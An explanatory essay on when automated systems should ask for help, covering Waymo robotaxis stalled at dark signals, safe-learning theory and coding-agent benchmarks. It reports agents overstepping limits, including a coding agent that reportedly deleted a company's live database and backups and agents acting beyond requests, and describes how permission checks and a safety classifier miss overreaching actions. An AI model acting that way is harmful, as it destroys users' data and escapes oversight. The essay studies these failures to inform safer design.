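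How much a refusal inconveniences the user depends on what they can do next. Someone who wants an actor's birthday can look it up in seconds, and might reasonably want the model to decline unless it is nearly certain. A wrong guess does little harm to someone who half remembers a film and wants its title, because they will recognise the right one. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence target, so in practice the developer chooses one for everybody or leaves the model to infer how much an error would matter.

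A model can also give a partial answer instead of guessing or refusing. If it has only the information that Kalai was born in the autumn, it could answer a question about his birthday with the season. A test that sorts every reply into right, wrong or declined may give that answer no credit, even though it gives the user all the relevant information the model has.

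## Robotaxis at dark traffic lights: when a whole fleet asks for help at once

A driverless taxi that declines to drive on stays in the road, and everybody behind it has to wait or find a way round, whereas a user can often look up the answer to a question that a language model declines.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped short of dark intersections with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle and drivers had to swerve around them.

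### A rule for one dark signal

A self-driving car's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is built to drive in, such as certain kinds of road, weather and times of day. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to declare this domain to the state and certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it. Waymo had designed its cars to handle dark traffic lights by treating them as four-way stops, where every driver halts and then takes a turn, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

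Sometimes a car also asked a remote worker to confirm that it should cross, and waited for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote workers answer specific requests but do not drive the cars, and the car's software can accept or reject their advice.

The minimal risk condition is the safe state a car falls back to when it cannot or should not finish a trip. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines it as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. That definition leaves out other harms a stopped car can cause, such as blocking a fire engine. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wants the industry's standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He says a car arguably belongs in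 a lower class of automation if it simply pauses in a lane of traffic where a human driver would not.

### How the afternoon went

Waymo (2026) gave its timeline in a filing to the state commission that licenses robotaxi services. The city's transport agency replied two weeks later with emergency-service records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026). The next table combines the two.

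| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Signals start to fail, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power |
| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo and arrives 40 minutes late |
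| 17:32 | Firefighters set out for another fire, where a Waymo blocks one of their units |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and hurries to park or recall its cars |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | Reports of trouble with driverless cars reach their peak |

Suspending the service did not clear the streets immediately, because the cars still had to park or return to a depot through the same traffic. Waymo could have paused earlier, but its managers told a city hearing in March that the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, and that they had wanted passengers to finish their trips, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

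Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many cars must have stopped more than once, though some reports described 1,500 stalled robotaxis. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that the count also includes stops in ordinary congestion. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, the company declined to tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic, so it is unclear whether a given stop lasted two minutes or an hour.

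The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the Saturday before. In seven of them, a Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was 41 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo knows of two cases in which first responders had to move a car themselves. SFMTA has documented at least four and thinks the true number is higher, because its staff had to put more urgent work ahead of keeping records.

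Waymo says the backlog of requests is why the cars sat at dark signals in the evening. But the backlog can't explain everything in the table, because the car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before requests surged.

### How 20 staff could leave 880 cars waiting

An invented example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars, each car requests help once every two hours, and each request takes a remote worker one minute to answer. That makes 1,000 requests every 120 minutes, enough to keep about 8 workers busy. The company employs 20 to be safe, so cars rarely wait.

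Then the power fails across the city, and each car needs help ten times an hour. It drives for five minutes, then spends a minute getting an answer. Helping the whole fleet would take 10,000 minutes of work an hour, or about 167 workers.

With only 20 workers, the company can answer 20 cars a minute. Answering all 1,000 takes 50 minutes, so in that time each car drives for five minutes, waits for 44 and spends one getting its answer. At any moment, about 100 cars are driving, 20 are getting an answer and 880 are waiting in the road.

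Hiring more workers doesn't help much. With 40 workers, about 760 cars would still be waiting. Keeping 167 on duty would solve the problem, but about 159 of them would be idle on an ordinary day. Reducing requests works better. If each car asked only once an hour, about 17 workers would be busy and the original 20 could cope. The company could also take cars off the road, but at ten requests an hour, 20 workers can support only 120 cars. It would have to remove the other 880 through streets where the traffic lights are dark.

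Waymo's real queue was clearly much shorter than the one in the example, since its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But its staffing was similar to the example's one worker for every 50 cars. In February 2026, it had about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. A Waymo product director told the March hearing, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), that the company analyses demand in detail and can bring in more remote staff when it rises, though this did not prevent the backlog on 20 December.

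Planning for average demand works when cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a parked lorry on one street and roadworks on another. In a power cut, they all need help for the same reason in the same hour. Mowbray did not apply his formula for accident rates to coal mines because it treated accidents as independent, and a help desk staffed for independent requests has the same weakness.

### Why each car's threshold went wrong

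Asking for help can be reasonable for each car and still be wrong for the fleet. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a doubtful car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing wrongly if it decides alone and a 1 in 10,000 chance if a person confirms. Suppose also that a wrong crossing does as much harm, on average, as blocking a lane for 10,000 minutes. Asking then lowers the chance of a wrong crossing by 0.0009, which prevents as much harm, on average, as nine minutes of blockage (0.0009 × 10,000).

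So the car should ask for help if the answer will come in less than nine minutes. On a normal day it comes almost at once. In the example above it takes 45 minutes, and asking does five times as much harm as it prevents. The intersection looks the same to the car in both cases, but the right choice changes because the other 999 cars are also asking. A threshold set one case at a time cannot take that into account, so it fails when every unit meets unfamiliar conditions at once. Each car also lengthens the wait for those that ask after it, a harm its own calculation leaves out.

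The rule for learning to defer, described earlier for clinicians, includes a penalty for asking, but most tests of the rule treat that penalty as fixed. Here it depends on the length of the queue. An operator could adjust the threshold for asking to the expected wait, or set a point at which waiting cars must pull over instead of staying in the lane. Waymo did not tell its fleet to pull over and park until it paused the service. Smith suspected that companies lack good systems for sorting requests when there are more than their staff can handle. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others and had to be freed before the others could move.

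In its filing, Waymo calls the outage "a novel challenge", which is fair as a description of how little evidence the company had. A single dark signal was a familiar case with a well-tried rule, but the evidence for the confirmation checks came from smaller outages and didn't cover hundreds of dark signals at once. Smith calls the conditions unusual but foreseeable, which seems right in a city that expects earthquakes.

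### The case for stopping

A company has to choose between playing safe, which may obstruct traffic, and driving through so that others can move, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. The argument for caution is strong, because a car that crosses at the wrong moment can kill somebody within a second, while most stopped cars delay other people by a few minutes.

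Waymo says the 7,000 crossings happened without incident. If so, and if we treat them as independent, we can be 95% confident that the risk of an incident was below about 1 in 2,300 per crossing. If all 1,593 long stops had been at dark signals and every car had driven on at that risk, we would expect at most 0.7 incidents.

But the 7,000 crossings include only those that a car was confident about or a person had approved. The cars that waited probably faced harder cases. If those were ten times as risky, driving on could have led to about seven incidents, and one serious crash might outweigh an evening of traffic jams. Asking a person doesn't guarantee a safe crossing either. Robotaxi companies told US Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but his office says that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo casts doubt on this.

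A blackout makes a blocked street more harmful than usual. The fire department received 58% more calls than on an average day, and emergency operators received 40% more. Other drivers can go round one stopped car in a quiet street, but several hundred in the same district can also block the alternative routes an ambulance would use. So stopping is a safe fallback only while few other cars are doing it, and the harm grows faster than the number of stopped cars.

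The city's filing does not record what happened to the patient whose ambulance was late, so these figures don't show whether driving on would have done less harm overall. The way the cars stopped is easier to fault, because pausing the service earlier and sending waiting cars to the kerb would have blocked fewer streets without making any car cross a junction while its software was uncertain.

### What Waymo and the state changed

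Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. In the example, reducing these requests was far more effective than doubling the staff. The company also gets an automatic alert when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. At the March hearing, it said it had improved staffing for large incidents but gave no numbers.

Both technical fixes are specific to dark signals, so they should help in the next power cut but do little in another kind of disaster. Telling every car at once to drive less cautiously is also risky, because if the instruction is wrong for some type of junction, the whole fleet will make the same mistake.

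California's new rules apply more broadly. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. Companies must also report immobilised vehicles, and the department can restrict the size of a fleet when public safety requires it. The power to restrict fleet size matters most here, because the number of cars limits how many can request help at once. The announcement mentions no deadline for answering requests from the cars themselves, and the December backlog began with those requests.

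San Francisco had also asked that companies write emergency plans scaled to the size of their fleets and test them with the city. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a September proposal in the same proceeding, covers permits, airports and exemptions but not emergency planning.

The state's emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Three days later, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymos in San Francisco's Presidio district, a problem that an update about dark signals could not have helped with. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that some ran out of power and had to be towed.

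On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets around the bay. This time Waymo had followed the storm and cut its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams. Reducing the fleet in advance limits how many cars can ask for help or block a road, whatever the reason. But it depends on a warning, which a company wouldn't have before a substation fire or an earthquake.

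## Agents that ask for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent is an AI system that works step by step with tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. A robotaxi that stops to ask a question can drive on once someone answers, but an agent that deletes a database may not be able to restore it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2026 case in which a coding agent that was supposed to work on a test version of PocketOS's software reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups.

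Most trial-and-error learning methods allow any number of mistakes as long as the average loss per step falls towards zero. This is fine for a program that recommends films, but an agent that learns this way would have to delete a database to find out that doing so is disastrous.

A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. If an agent gets through 1,000 steps without an irreversible error, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 0.3% per step. At a rate of 0.3%, it would have about a 95% chance of making at least one such error in the next 1,000 steps. Records of other people's disasters can help, but they don't cover situations that nobody has met. The agent therefore has to learn from somebody who already knows which actions are safe.

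### Being right or saying "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) set a strict standard for learning of this kind in *Knows What It Knows*. For each new case, the learner must either give an answer within a set margin of the truth or reply "I don't know", after which it sees the right answer. A single wrong answer fails the whole run, and the chance of failure must stay below a chosen limit. The number of "I don't know" replies is also capped. The standard applies even if an opponent picks the cases, so new cases need not resemble old ones.

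If the answers contain no noise, a learner can meet this standard by answering only when all the rules that fit the evidence agree, which is the strategy El-Yaniv and Wiener used for error-free classification. Each "I don't know" then eliminates at least one rule, so the number of such replies is at most the number of rules minus one.

Suppose a robot works on a loft floor of ten panels in a line, and only the first six can hold its weight. When it can't tell whether a panel is sound, it asks a caretaker.

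| What the robot assumes | How the panels come up | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Any panel could be weak | In any order | 10 |
| Panels are sound up to some point and weak beyond it | One by one from the near end | 7 |
| Panels are sound up to some point and weak beyond it | The robot chooses which to ask about | 4 |

A robot that assumes a single boundary has 11 possible rules, so it never needs more than ten requests. Here it finds the boundary with the seventh answer. If the robot can ask about any panel, it can start in the middle and roughly halve the possibilities with each request.

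The saving depends entirely on the assumption about the boundary. If panel 3 is rotten, a robot that first asks about panel 5 and learns that it is sound will conclude that panel 3 is sound too, and fall through. Li, Littman and Walsh assume that the true rule is among those the learner considers, and they leave the case where it isn't as an open problem.

Never being wrong can also require a huge number of requests for help. Suppose an action is safe only if certain conditions all hold, and the learner must learn which of 40 possible conditions matter. A learner that is allowed to guess makes at most 41 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong may have to reply "I don't know" about a million times.

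The theory doesn't specify what an agent should do when it doesn't know. In a route-finding example, Li, Littman and Walsh have the agent assume that an unknown road costs nothing to travel, then take it to learn the actual cost. That works well for finding cheap routes, but it is trial and error again, so an agent that could do irreversible harm has to ask somebody instead.

### Planning for the worst plausible case

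*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps a list of possible models of the world and updates the probability of each. Starting with the most probable, the agent adds models to a set until their combined probability passes a threshold, β. It then picks the plan whose worst result across those models is best.

Suppose an agent has to free up space on a server. It estimates that an old folder is 80% likely to be unused and 16% likely to hold the only copy of the company's accounts. Deleting the folder is worth 1 if it is unused and 0 if it holds the accounts. Moving it to cheaper storage is worth 0.7 either way. Deletion looks better on average, at 0.80 against 0.67. With β at 0.95, the agent has to consider both models. The worst case is 0 for deleting and 0.7 for moving, so it moves the folder. With β at 0.75, it considers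 only the more likely model and deletes the folder.

The agent can also defer to a mentor, who then acts on its behalf. At each step, it samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. So it would defer if deletion were the only option.

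Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that, for any particular event in a broad class of events that have never happened, designers can make the agent as unlikely as they wish to be the first to cause it by setting β high enough. This holds even if nobody can describe the event in advance.

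The proof uses a hypothetical world that is identical to the true one, except that all reward stops permanently once the event occurs. Until then, no observation can distinguish the two worlds, so the agent never rules out the hypothetical one. If β is high enough, the agent always considers this world, and any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero.

The chance that the agent breaks precedent is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the probability the agent initially gave the true model and c is the ratio of the doomed version's probability to the true model's. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, β must be 0.9999995 to keep this upper bound at 5%. Letting the mentor act for a while first would raise w and so allow a lower β.

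An agent this cautious is as wary of good new events as of bad ones. The guarantee for an event also no longer holds once the mentor has caused it, even by accident. The biggest limitation is that the agent needs too much computation to be practical with anything but very simple models of the world.

### When requests can become rare

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) work out how quickly an agent can stop asking a mentor for help. In their model, every step carries some chance of catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The agent can learn only by asking the mentor, who shows it the right action for the current situation.

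They first prove that safety is impossible without further assumptions. In the worst case, an agent whose requests for help become rare will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose situations are points on a line divided into 10,000 sections, and the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the others. A wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that takes a million steps and asks for help 1,000 times can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. In the others it has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the million steps is less than 1 in 50,000.

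The result changes under two conditions. The mentor's policy must come from a known family of policies simple enough that an agent could learn them if mistakes were harmless. Similar situations must also call for similar actions, so that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues propose the following method for this case.

1. At random moments, ask the mentor, and give more weight to the candidate policies that match the answer.
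2. At other times, pick a candidate policy according to those weights and look up the action it recommends.
3. Take that action if the mentor has chosen it in a sufficiently similar situation. Otherwise, ask.

The random requests make wrong actions rare, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As the number of steps grows, the share of steps with a request and the extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor acting alone both fall to zero.

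The guaranteed improvement is slow when situations have many features. With one feature, the agent needs roughly 64 times as many steps to halve its rate of requests and eight times as many to halve the extra risk. With ten features, it needs about 4 trillion times as many steps to halve its rate of requests and 2 million times as many to halve the extra risk. An agent may do better than the guarantee, but a software project has far more than ten features that matter.

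### What the guarantees take for granted

A guarantee that an agent will do about as well as its mentor doesn't make the agent safe if the mentor is reckless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application unless there is a mentor who is almost always safe. The mentor also has to be available, and Waymo's remote workers were not during the power cut.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that share a person's limited attention. An agent that lacks some information can search for it or ask. Once the agent has finished everything it can do without the information, two thresholds on the number of failed searches determine whether it should search again or ask. If the agent has more work that doesn't depend on the answer, it can be better to ask sooner, presumably because the agent loses less while it waits.

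Cohen and Hutter point out that somebody who would never end up in a disaster through their own actions may still fail to recognise a series of actions that leads to one. This is a problem for most deployed agents, because they propose an action for a person to approve. In all three theories, the agent instead learns the right answer or action from somebody else.

A usable measure of similarity is also hard to find. Plaut and colleagues suggest a detector of unfamiliar inputs, but these detectors often miss unfamiliar cases that are close to familiar ones, as they did with the red wines. For example, the command to delete a test database may differ by one word from the command to delete the live one.

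The theories also assume that the true rule, world or mentor is among the possibilities the agent started with. If one task in 200 is always of a new kind, the share of tasks on which the agent asks for help should level off near 0.5%, and a further fall would be a warning sign. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether requests can become rare for an agent that has only one attempt and whose actions permanently change what it can do next. An agent working on a company's live systems is often in that position.

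### How often a coding agent stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it run without approving individual actions in over 40% of sessions, versus about 20% for newer users. They had switched from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in.

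Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of these stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% to get approval before acting. Anthropic concedes that Claude Code may have stopped at the wrong moments or asked needless questions. The data also can't show how often it should have asked but didn't.

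Watching an agent and interrupting it when it goes wrong is a good way to correct ongoing work, but a single irreversible command may finish before anyone reacts. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, about four of every 500 actions would be irreversible.

### Tests with missing information

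Researchers can remove information from a task to measure how often an agent fails to ask for it. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that models struggled to tell incomplete programming instructions from complete ones, although interacting with the user improved their results by up to 74%.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 tasks, each with three to five added gaps or contradictions, and gave them a tool for asking a simulated person about these. Many of the gaps became apparent only after the agent started work. The next table gives results for the database tasks, where success means solving a task in at least one of three attempts.

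| | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

On the software engineering tasks, no model succeeded more than 10% of the time when it had to ask. Success rates fell so steeply partly because an agent had to fill every gap to succeed. An agent that noticed each of four gaps 80% of the time would notice all four in 41% of attempts. Trinh and colleagues also trained a model with 32 billion parameters to ask about real gaps without asking needless questions. Its questions and success rate improved, and the gains carried over between the two kinds of task.

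Newer models do well when somebody tells them to ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 100 projects based on real freelance jobs and instructed them to question the client before building anything. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on a test about what the client wanted, and its software passed every check on 67% of the projects. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3% and passed 60%. But the test doesn't show whether these models would have asked without the instruction. The agents also had something close to an ideal mentor, because the simulated client always replied and another program checked each reply.

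An agent can score well on asking for help by asking every time, so *CLEAT* (2026) reports how its trained agent handled both vague and complete instructions. The agent asked for help with 86% of the vague instructions, and it judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of cases across both kinds.

Asking questions may also help an agent finish its task more than it helps the agent stay within its constraints. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that answers to agents' questions would raise the success rate by about 15 percentage points when the goal is unclear, but would do little to reduce constraint violations.

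Ji and colleagues tested whether agents become more careful when a mistake would do more damage. They gave agents 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of code, and worded each request in 32 ways. The versions differed in how clear the intended action was, how precisely the request identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread irreversibly through a shared system. The agents ran without asking for approval of each action.

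Among runs in which an agent acted, 68% were correct and stayed within the request when it named a unique target, but only 9% did when the target's description was vaguest. The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would be widespread and irreversible (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). They acted on a wrong target or went further than the request in 27% to 46% of all runs, depending on the agent.

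How often an agent asked for help depended on the model and its harness, the program that carries out the model's commands. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% or 45%, depending on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but only 11% in another, perhaps because OpenAI's harness makes asking easier. Four of the five combinations used small models, so stronger models may respond more to the danger.

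### Different thresholds for different actions

Chow's rule for character readers also applies to agents. The more harm an error would do, the less doubt an agent needs before it asks for help. Suppose answering a question takes someone a minute. If a wrong edit would take ten minutes to undo, the agent should ask when the edit is more than 10% likely to be wrong. If deleting the wrong database would take 10,000 minutes to undo, it should ask when the chance of that mistake is above 1 in 10,000. An agent with one threshold for both would either interrupt people constantly about edits or risk the database too readily.

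Claude Code's "auto mode" treats actions differently according to what they can damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those in its project without a check, because the user can review the edits through version control. Most other actions, such as shell commands, go to a classifier, a separate model that can block them. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer approach, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it has to turn to a person.

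In early tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of actions in ordinary use but let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

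### When people approve without reading

People stop reading requests for permission when there are too many, so requiring a person to approve every action can be less safe than it seems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only one request in 100 were dangerous.

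An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product, but neither point easily explains why refusals fell during a session.

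If people refuse only 13.6% of dangerous requests, asking prevents less harm than the earlier calculation assumed, so the threshold for the database rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,400. Asking more often can also make an agent less safe. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and requests approval for all of them. If the user catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% in the rest, they catch 11% overall. If the agent asks only about the 20 riskiest actions, and these include 80% of the dangerous ones, the user catches 17% of that 80%, or nearly 14% of all dangerous actions.

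People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents, although many of those rejections are probably more about taste than danger. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its automatic reviewer interrupts the user at least once in only about 7% of chats.

An agent can sometimes ask another program for help before asking a person. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant for Shopify merchants in which a coordinating model passes requests to smaller specialised ones. They trained the specialised models to report why they could not handle a request: it was ambiguous, it lacked information, it needed a missing capability, or it belonged with another model. The coordinator can then redirect the request or ask the merchant. The share of correct responses rose from 68.5%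 to 78.9%.

A company can also make more actions reversible. If a storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days, a wrong deletion may take a few minutes to undo instead of destroying months of work, so the agent can safely act when it is much less certain. But the copies have to be kept where the agent can't delete them, since the agent at PocketOS deleted the backups too.
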